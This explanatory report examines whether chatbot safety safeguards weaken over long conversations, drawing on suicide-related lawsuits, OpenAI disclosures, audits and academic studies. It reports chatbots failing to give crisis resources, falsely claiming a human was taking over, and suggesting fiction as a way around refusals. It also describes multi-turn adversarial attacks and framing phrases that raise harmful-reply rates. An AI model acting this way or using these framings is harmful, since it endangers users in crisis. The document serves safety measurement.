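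A constant chance of an unsafe reply as low as 0.5 percent does not fit the worst real logs. Zane Shamblin sent at least 30 messages about his death before ChatGPT first gave him a hotline number, and Allan Brooks alleges that he asked it for a reality check more than 50 times and that it failed each time. Even two or three failures in a row would be very unlikely at 0.5 percent, unless one bad reply makes the next more likely. Either the chance rose during these conversations, or it was high for these users from the start because of the model, the saved memory or the way they wrote. Selection supports the second explanation, because if the chance varies widely among hundreds of millions of users, those for whom it is highest are the most likely to end up in a lawsuit.

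### Unsafe replies by position

To tell a length effect from an exposure effect, researchers need the number of unsafe replies per crisis message at each position in a conversation. In another invented example, 1,000 users each send ten crisis messages and 100 users each send 400, and each user has only one conversation.

| Position of the crisis message | Crisis messages | Unsafe replies at a constant 0.5% | Unsafe replies if the chance rises to 2% |
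|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 10th | 11,000 | 55 | 55 |
| 11th to 400th | 39,000 | 195 | 780 |

Even if every reply is equally likely to be unsafe, 78 percent of the unsafe replies come after the tenth message, because most of the messages do. A higher rate of unsafe replies after the tenth message than before it would be evidence that conversation length has an effect.

Even that comparison can mislead, because only heavy users send an 11th message. Suppose each user's chance of a safety failure per message stays constant throughout a conversation, but is 1 percent for heavy users, who may be more seriously ill, and 0.4 percent for the rest. The overall rate would then more than double, from 0.45 percent in the first ten messages to 1 percent afterward, even though conversation length had no effect. Comparing each heavy user's later messages with the same user's earlier ones avoids this problem.

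One person's log is too small to compare failure rates when failures are rare. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 0.5 percent from one of 1 percent, a researcher needs about 4,700 crisis messages in each group. Adam Raine, whose log is among the largest in the suits, mentioned suicide 213 times.

### What OpenAI has counted

The best public figures on how many users are in crisis come from OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025), which gives them as shares of users and messages. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the user shares into numbers of people by assuming 800 million weekly users.

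| Sign in the chats | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows can't be added together, because one person can show several signs. The weekly figures can't be added up over a year either, because many of the same people probably return the next week. In the first row, the user share covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message share also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Dividing one by the other would therefore not give the number of crisis messages per person.

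OpenAI cautions that small differences in method can change such figures considerably, and compares detecting these cases to testing for a rare disease. Suppose its software correctly classified 99 percent of users who showed suicidal intent and 99 percent of those who did not. Among a million users, 1,500 of whom showed such intent, it would correctly flag 1,485 and wrongly flag 9,985 others. OpenAI presumably corrects for this, but the post does not explain how.

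These figures give the denominator, the number of people at risk, but not the numerator, the number of unsafe replies they received. OpenAI estimates that unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm fell by 65 percent, which could mean a fall from 10 percent to 3.5 percent or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. With 1.2 million people at risk each week, those two possibilities would mean very different numbers of unsatisfactory replies.

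Newer publications have not filled the gap. In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users but did not update the share of users in crisis. If that share had stayed at 0.15 percent, about 1.35 million users a week would have been in crisis. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) again reports improvements without baseline rates.

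More data may be coming. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reports that OpenAI has released its first report on teen use, and *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. A failure rate in real conversations, split by the number of preceding messages, would help show whether safety fails more often in long conversations.

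### The figure of 1,500 people a week

The Raines' lawyers cite an estimate that sounds like a count of deaths. According to *News Alert*, Altman "admitted he estimates" that 1,500 people a week were talking to ChatGPT about suicide before they ended their lives. The estimate directly follows a claim that OpenAI's systems had flagged users' chats, so a reader could easily assume it came from the company's logs.

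The 1,500 figure appears to come from a quick calculation Altman made in the Carlson interview. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, he starts with 15,000 suicides a week worldwide, estimates that about 10 percent of the world talks to ChatGPT, and arrives at 1,500. He adds "assuming this is right" and says that these people "probably talked about it". The press summary omits the first qualification and states the second as fact, but Roytburg (2025), in *‘I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched’*, reported the number as conditional.

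Altman's starting point is roughly right. WHO, the United Nations health agency, estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 14,000 a week, and ten percent of that is 1,400. But the calculation assumes that people who die by suicide use ChatGPT as often as everyone else, although both suicide rates and ChatGPT use vary with age and country. It also contains no information about what anyone wrote to ChatGPT or how ChatGPT replied.

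The same method would give 1,500 suicides a week among the customers of any soft drink that a tenth of the world buys. The figure for ChatGPT would be 1,500 whether ChatGPT prevented suicides, caused them or made no difference. It may be close to the number of ChatGPT users who die by suicide each week, but it is not a count of conversations that went wrong, and Altman did not present it as one.

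### A search for the missing totals

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) asked how many conversations go wrong each year when Americans seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, meaning that the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. They found no public source with complete data on how many such conversations take place or how many go wrong.

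They then searched two databases of AI incidents. After they removed duplicates and general stories, the OECD's database listed one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025. The AI Incident Database had two individual cases in 2024 and six in 2025.

The increase does not show that chatbots became more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count depends on how readily people report harm, how many people use the technology, and how often each use causes harm. The databases also depend on the press. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 9,705 entries from three of them, with a single media article representing each entry. A case therefore has to pass through most of the same filter as the lawsuits to be included, and dramatic events reported in English have the best chance.

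To get around this, Mengesha and colleagues made their own estimates. They applied OpenAI's 0.15 percent figure to the estimated number of Americans who use any chatbot each week, and took the share of bad replies from OpenAI's published test results.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with an unsafe response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
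| Implied failure rate | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, harm grew while each conversation became safer. The absolute numbers are almost certainly much too high, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies. It warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The trend is somewhat more reliable, because a similar exaggeration in both years would partly cancel out. But it still depends on assuming that a share from October 2025 also held in January 2024, and that ChatGPT's results apply to every other chatbot. The researchers' own model puts the probability of their conclusion at only 59 percent.

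Their estimates also combine conversations of every length, so the same table could result if chatbots had become safer in short conversations and more dangerous in long ones.

### What a real denominator looks like

A company with access to its own logs can produce much better evidence. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 randomly chosen conversations with Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. A language model screened every conversation for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then reviewed the flagged conversations that Ash's separate safety software had not already caught.

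| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Screening model raised a flag | 576 | 224 |
| Safety software had already caught it | 300 | 156 |
| Clinicians reviewed | 276 | 68 |
| Clinicians confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| Ash gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The screening rule was stricter in December, so the two columns are not directly comparable. All three failures involved self-harm rather than suicidal thoughts. In one, Ash got the user to promise to contact another person but gave no hotline number.

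Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38 percent, or three out of 800 flagged conversations. But clinicians judged 264 of the 800 to be false alarms. Without those, the rate is 0.56 percent, assuming that all the cases the safety software caught were genuine. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the software missed, where the user depended on Ash's own reply, the rate is 3.75 percent, ten times the published figure. This last rate is probably the closest to what the lawsuits are about.

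Clinicians also read a random sample of 600 conversations, without knowing how the software had classified them. They found six with a real risk, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. The paper concludes that the failure rate is probably below 0.5 percent, but this is a share of all conversations, and 99 percent of them involved no crisis. For conversations with a real risk, six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 46 percent.

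The audit does not sort conversations by length, so it provides no evidence about a length effect, but it does show that the calculation is feasible. OpenAI has a small team that reads disturbing chats and cannot keep up with them, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. Reading random messages would not be practical either. If 0.05 percent of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would have to read about 19 million messages to find the two groups of 4,700 crisis messages mentioned earlier. It would need software to find the likely crisis messages and clinicians to check a sample, much as Slingshot AI did. Simulations, such as the more than 50,000 conversations that the research lab Transluce generated in 2026, have a known total from the start, but their users are not real.

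### Case reports in medicine

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient falls ill after taking a new drug. They can publish a case report describing the patient, the drug and the illness in detail. If several similar reports appear, regulators know what to look for. But the reports do not show how often the drug causes the illness, because nobody has counted the patients who took the drug and stayed well, or those who developed the same illness without it.

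The lawsuits resemble medical case reports, except that a plaintiff's lawyer has to blame the chatbot, while a doctor usually has no financial stake in blaming the drug. The defendant also has a reason to dispute the details, which can improve the record if both sides have the logs.

A single patient can sometimes provide strong evidence about cause by serving as their own control. If a rash disappears when the patient stops taking a drug and returns when they start again, the drug is probably responsible, provided nothing else changed. The equivalent test for a chatbot would be to send the same crisis message late in a long conversation, then in a new conversation with memory turned off, and then in the long one again.

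No plaintiff's log contains a clean version of this test, because a conversation only gets longer, and other things change as it does. Comparing early and late replies to Adam Raine has the same weakness, since his illness, his questions and the model all changed.

### What the suits can prove

The suits still have value as evidence about safety because they can prove that a failure is possible. At ChatGPT's scale, even a rare failure matters. If each of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal intent in a given week sent one crisis message, the hypothetical failure rate of 0.5 percent would produce 6,000 unsafe replies that week.

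Testers can also learn from the logs about kinds of failure they may not think to look for. Testers who asked only direct questions would not have found that ChatGPT could falsely tell a suicidal user that a human was taking over, or that it would suggest fiction as an excuse for asking a question it was about to refuse. Two weeks after the Raines sued, Altman acknowledged to Carlson that ChatGPT might answer a dangerous question if the user claimed to be writing a story. He said it would be reasonable to refuse such requests from minors and users in a fragile state, even if some of them really were writing fiction.

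The suits probably also led OpenAI to disclose more. The Raines' lawyers argue in *News Alert* that their suit forced the company's admission about long conversations, which is plausible because the admission came on the day they sued. OpenAI released the first estimates of how many users show suicidal intent two months later, five days after the amended complaint, although it presented them as part of a report on improvements to its model. OpenAI still chose which figures to release, and it has not published how often ChatGPT's replies to real users in crisis are unsafe.

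## Tests and company data on conversation length

On August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Plaintiffs in many later suits repeat this claim.

OpenAI had probably seen the problem in its own data, since it can study far more conversations than any outsider and its admission gave its opponents an argument. But it gave no failure rate, number of messages or model name. The Raines' lawyers allege that OpenAI concealed the flaw while it worked on a fix. The post supports the claim that it was working on a fix, but says only that the company learned of the flaw "over time", which could mean before it launched GPT-4o, in the months after, or only that summer.

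OpenAI's one example, in which the safeguards fail "after many messages over a long period of time", is also ambiguous because it combines conversation length with duration of use. The safeguards could also fail after many messages if the chance of failure were the same at every message. OpenAI's statement that training degrades as an exchange grows is a clearer claim of a length effect, but it needs data to support it.

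### GPT-4o's two scores

The Raines found some numbers in the system card for GPT-5, which OpenAI had published 19 days earlier. A system card is a developer's report on the safety tests of a new model, often with older models for comparison. According to the Raines, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on self-harm instructions when each test was a single prompt, and 73.5 percent when each test was a dialogue with several rounds. They argue that OpenAI had "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores" by relying on single prompts.

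The two tests differed in difficulty as well as format, so their scores can't show how much of the 26.5-point drop came from longer exchanges and how much from harder cases. The dialogues almost certainly came from OpenAI's Production Benchmarks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company made this set difficult on purpose and built it around cases its models were still handling badly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company introduced the set because models were already scoring near the maximum on the older tests.

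Later scores on the Production Benchmarks give some idea of how much the test itself matters. OpenAI reported results for the same two versions of GPT-5 in the October 2025 addendum and again in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1:

| Version of GPT-5 | Self-harm instructions, addendum | Self-harm instructions, GPT-5.1 card | Self-harm intent, addendum | Self-harm intent, GPT-5.1 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
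| August 15 | 80.5% | 85.8% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| October 3 | 89.0% | 94.3% | 93.3% | 89.3% |

Both versions gained 5.3 points on instructions between the two documents, presumably because OpenAI had changed the test cases or the grading. On intent, the October version scored almost six points higher than the other version in the addendum, but no higher in the GPT-5.1 card. Scores can evidently differ this much without any change in the model. A drop of 26.5 points is much larger, but the tests also differed much more, since models had nearly mastered one and the other was built from their failures.

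The Raines' narrower point still holds. GPT-4o failed about a quarter of these hard dialogues despite its perfect score on single prompts, so a company that relied on single-prompt tests would have missed the problem, whatever its cause. To measure the effect of the dialogue, OpenAI would have to resend the last request of each dialogue on its own and compare the scores.

### OpenAI's figures since October 2025

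OpenAI has reported progress on long conversations several times since then, each time with a different test.

| Date | Test | Reported result | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Hard long conversations based on real situations | Over 95% reliability | Number of messages; score on short versions |
| March 2026 | Simulated users in extended conversations | GPT-5.4 Thinking better than earlier models | Results by position in the conversation |
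| May 2026 | Long conversations in which the risk becomes clear gradually | Safe responses on suicide and self-harm up 50% | Starting rate |
| September 2026 | Risk that emerges from the wider context | GPT-6 Astra safer than GPT-5.6 Sol | Any figure for long conversations |

The October 2025 result comes closest to confirming that safety had fallen with length. In a chart caption about long conversations asking for instructions for self-harm or suicide, OpenAI wrote that the newest GPT-5 was safer and that "its safety holds up better over long conversations". This implies that the older version became less safe as conversations grew longer. OpenAI did not give the size of the fall in the caption, and the result concerns GPT-5, while most of the early suits blame GPT-4o.

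The figure of over 95 percent is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted. If it applies to whole conversations, about one hard conversation in 20 goes wrong. If it applies to single replies, a user who sends 20 hard messages has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one bad reply. The figure also depends on who grades the replies. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge replies about mental health, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

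For the March 2026 test, OpenAI replaced fixed dialogues with simulated users who react to what the model writes. It checked every reply instead of only the last one, and reported the share that complied with its policies. This design is better because the model's replies can lead the conversation into failures that a fixed dialogue would not allow. But an average over all replies, like Steven Adler's chart of the Brooks conversation, does not show when the failures happened. OpenAI must have the position of each reply, so it could publish compliance rates by position without running new tests.

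In May 2026 OpenAI reported relative gains, which reveal a little about how often replies were safe before. If "improved by 50%" means that the share of safe replies grew by half, that share was at most 67 percent before, since it can't exceed 100 percent now. By the same reasoning, the earlier share was at most 72 percent in OpenAI's test of risk spread over several conversations, where GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39 percent on suicide and self-harm. These limits don't hold if the percentages refer to cuts in unsafe replies, and OpenAI's post doesn't make clear which it meant.

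The October and May tests used different kinds of requests, so the May starting point of 67 percent or less need not conflict with the 95 percent from seven months earlier. In October the user asked for instructions outright, while in May the later request looked ordinary and was dangerous only because of the earlier messages. A model can be good at refusing explicit requests late in a conversation and still fail to recognize a veiled one.

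In the May test, the long history should have made the model safer. Stamatis and colleagues found a real case where the history would have helped in their audit of the mental health chatbot Ash. One user had set up a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colors for how close the user was to acting. Stamatis and colleagues report that when the user later wrote only in that code, the app's separate safety software did not react, though anyone who had read the earlier messages would have understood. OpenAI now has a model write short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. These summaries address lost context, which is a different problem from safety training that fades as the context grows.

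There is less public evidence for the newest models. OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra handles dangerous situations more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when the risk comes from the context rather than an explicit request. That is probably true, but it compares two models, not short and long conversations.

### Users who keep pushing

Outside researchers have measured how safety changes from one reply to the next. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three models that anyone can download and run. One copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a single harmful goal, and another copy answered. The goal was either specialized medical advice that should come from a professional, such as medication dosing, or dangerous information about building weapons. A separate program, Llama Guard, labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

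For the first six replies, they generated two versions of every message and followed every branch. For the longer conversations, they sampled 2,500 for each model and goal and continued each to the 51st reply.

| Model | Goal | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th | Safe at 51st |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
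| | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The decline is large and appears in all six rows. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of it had happened by the sixth reply, when most people would not yet call the conversation long, and the rest happened over the next 45 replies.

Salmani and Lewis do not claim that length alone caused the decline. The number of messages, the repeated requests and the model's earlier concessions all grew together. They also checked whether the simulated user became more aggressive. Llama Guard tended to rate the user's messages as safer as the conversation went on, while the model's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that something in the accumulated history contributed to the decline, probably the model's earlier unsafe replies. The check isn't conclusive, because a politely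 worded follow-up can pursue the same goal, and the surrounding conversation may influence how Llama Guard labels a reply.

The study resembles some of the lawsuits more than others. Sam Nelson reportedly kept rewording his questions about drugs, much as the simulated user did. But Zane Shamblin was not trying to extract forbidden information on his last night, and Juliana Peralta was not trying to get around safeguards when she told Hero that she felt suicidal. The study also tested much smaller models than those behind ChatGPT, and neither of the simulated user's goals concerned suicide.

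Newer commercial models did much better under similar pressure when the subject was suicide. Stamatis and colleagues repeated a published test in which a user tries to get information about suicide or self-harm methods by reframing the request over several messages. Three GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and Ash all scored close to 100 percent. Developers may have trained their models on this kind of attack, which has been public for some time, and the test dialogues are much shorter than the conversations in the lawsuits. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that every model's safeguards fail once a conversation has several rounds.

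A short phrase can affect a chatbot's replies as much as a long argument. In another of their tests, which used single prompts about suicide and self-harm, adding "This is for a presentation" raised Kimi K2's rate of harmful replies from 12.7 to 58.1 percent. The same words raised GPT-5.1's rate from 44 to 54 percent and lowered GPT-5.2's from 29 to 23 percent. Adam Raine's fictional character worked similarly. If such phrases became more common as a study's conversations got longer, researchers would mistake their effect for an effect of length.

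### When the user declines help

People in crisis often refuse a referral. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested how 17 chatbots respond after such refusals, using 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026. The scripted user disclosed a wish to be dead, active suicidal thoughts or an intent to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

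In 99.7 percent of the conversations, the first reply contained a referral. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations.

A complaint about such a conversation would resemble many already filed, with the chatbot giving a hotline at the start and none later. But the chatbot dropped the referral in its second reply, after only three messages. It did so after the user declined help, so the length of the conversation is a poor explanation. Something similar happened in Zane's last conversation. He told ChatGPT he couldn't go on, and it immediately stopped encouraging him to live.

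In 54 percent of the conversations, the chatbot also recommended help again after the change of subject, when the conversation was longer than before. It was much more likely to do so if the user had disclosed an intent to act. In the researchers' script, every extra exchange comes with another refusal, so to test length properly they would need another script in which the user chats about something neutral for the same number of messages instead of refusing.

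Nepal and colleagues compared five pairs of consecutive versions on this measure, and in all five the newer version stopped refusing sooner. In the two OpenAI pairs, the average number of refusals fell by about half. OpenAI's own tests show improvement over roughly the same period. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI's main score measures whether a reply contains something its policies forbid. A warm reply that offers company but no hotline can pass, and Adam got that kind of reply after he reported his first attempt.

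It is debatable whether dropping the referral makes a chatbot less safe. The Claude models rarely repeated it, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral, but asked about safety in only 0.7 percent of its replies once the subject had changed. No one, including Nepal and colleagues, yet knows which approach helps people more. More worrying, chatbots that stopped referring sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2 percent asked what was keeping the user from seeking it.

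The tests ran through the developers' programming interfaces with no standing instructions, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

### A worsening crisis at a fixed length

In most of the suits, the user's condition worsened as the conversations accumulated. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the user's condition can matter apart from conversation length. The researchers kept every conversation at 20 turns and varied the stage of the crisis. A language model played six characters, from a teenager to an elderly widow. It played each character once with suicidal thoughts but no plan, and once with an explicit plan. Another model, GPT-5.4, marked harmful behavior in each reply, such as glorifying suicide or discouraging human contact.

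The researchers, most of whom work for a Singapore government agency, collected 960 conversations through the public versions of the products. The products included Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner, and three Character.AI characters.

| Chatbot | Harmful behaviors per conversation, suicidal thoughts | Harmful behaviors per conversation, explicit plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
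| Grok 4.3 | 8.9 | 15.1 |
| Replika | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 10.6 | 21.2 |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 12.2 | 17.9 |

If a Replika user moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan over several weeks, the replies would probably become far worse even if every conversation was the same length, while replies from GPT-5.5 would probably improve. The user's condition is therefore a confounder strong enough to produce the kind of decline that the lawsuits describe, though whether replies get worse or better depends on the product. The study did not include GPT-4o, so it can't show whether this effect made the replies to Adam or Zane better or worse.

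Liao and colleagues caution that GPT-5.4 may simply detect more harm when the conversation is more explicit. That could inflate the second column, but it doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.5's number fell under the same judge. Bias toward a model from the same company might explain part of that drop.

The results also fit the earlier Character.AI suits, which suggest that the safeguard was never strong. The companion apps recognized fairly often that the user was in danger, but still gave harmful replies. Their crisis referral rate was 5.4 percent, compared with 82.9 percent for the general chatbots.

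GPT-5.4 labeled each turn separately and the researchers have released their data, so someone could check whether harmful replies cluster late in the 20 turns. The check would not cover anything after turn 20. Pilot conversations of up to 30 turns had mostly settled into a pattern by turn 15.

### Replaying a real message

The studies so far either hold length fixed or vary something else along with it. In a more decisive test, researchers would take a crisis message from late in a real conversation log and send it to the same version of the model with the full history, with a neutral history of the same length, and with no history. They would run each condition many times and count the unsafe replies.

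Comparing the full history with no history measures whether the conversation mattered at all. Comparing the neutral history with no history isolates length itself, because hundreds of messages about recipes add bulk without adding despair. Comparing the full history with the neutral one isolates what the two sides had written. Some invented failure rates show how researchers could read the results:

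| Full history | Neutral history | No history | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 10% | Length alone weakens the safeguard |
| 40% | 10% | 10% | The content of the conversation weakens it |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | The model handles this message badly anywhere |
| 10% | 40% | 40% | The history warns the model and makes it safer |

To help with the second row, researchers could run a fourth version that keeps the user's messages but replaces the chatbot's earlier replies with safe ones. If the failure rate then dropped, the model had been imitating its own earlier replies, and if it stayed high, the user's messages were enough to cause the failures. This matters for the remedy because a company can't prevent users from being in despair, but it could prevent a model from building on its own bad replies.

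They could also cut the full history to its last 50, 200 or 500 messages. This would produce the curve of safety against conversation length that OpenAI's August 2025 statement implies but does not give. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* reports the closest published experiment. Some models got worse as a delusional history grew and others became more cautious, so the curve may well differ by model. But a longer delusional history contains more delusion as well as more text, and only a comparison with a neutral history of equal length can separate their effects.

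The test needs a message that is concerning even without the earlier conversation. Zane's remark about his goodbye note and Allan Brooks's question about whether he sounded delusional both qualify. Sewell Setzer's last messages, about coming home, would look harmless without the history, so a pleasant reply to them would not be evidence of a safety failure. The system's standing instructions and any saved memory would have to stay the same in all three versions, or the test would also measure their effects.

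Replaying a message also solves the problem of small samples, because a researcher can send it to the model as often as necessary. About 80 replies per version give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 20 and 40 percent. The result would be precise only for that message from that user, so a general claim would require testing many messages from many users.

The main obstacle to rerunning the logs is access to the original model. GPT-4o went through several versions, and by May 2026 ChatGPT's default was GPT-5.5 Instant. Once a company withdraws a version, outsiders can't run it, and the company can do so only if it has kept a copy. Running the logs through a current model would be useful for today's users, but a safe reply from GPT-5.5 would not show that GPT-4o would have replied safely in a short conversation, or that length caused GPT-4o's failure in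 a long one.

The other obstacle is that the logs are sealed or incomplete. OpenAI filed Adam's transcripts under seal, and Zane's public transcript lacks the model version and anything that saved memory had added. Even a plaintiff who hands over every message can't supply the standing instructions, which only OpenAI has. A judge could solve this by ordering OpenAI to run the test on a protocol that both sides' experts had agreed on, without releasing the private messages.

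OpenAI already has most of the method for testing safety in long conversations. Before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, it took real conversations between users and GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had the new model write a new final reply to each. Software then labeled the new replies. OpenAI estimated, for example, that 99.9534 percent of them would comply with its harassment policy, or all but about one in 2,100. It acknowledged that it can't reconstruct every real context faithfully. A rate calculated over all replies is also a poor measure of how the model responds to the few users in danger.

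The company used the method to compare a new model with an old one, and it always included the real conversation history. To measure the effect of length, it would have to select conversations that end in a crisis message and rerun that message with a neutral history and with no history.
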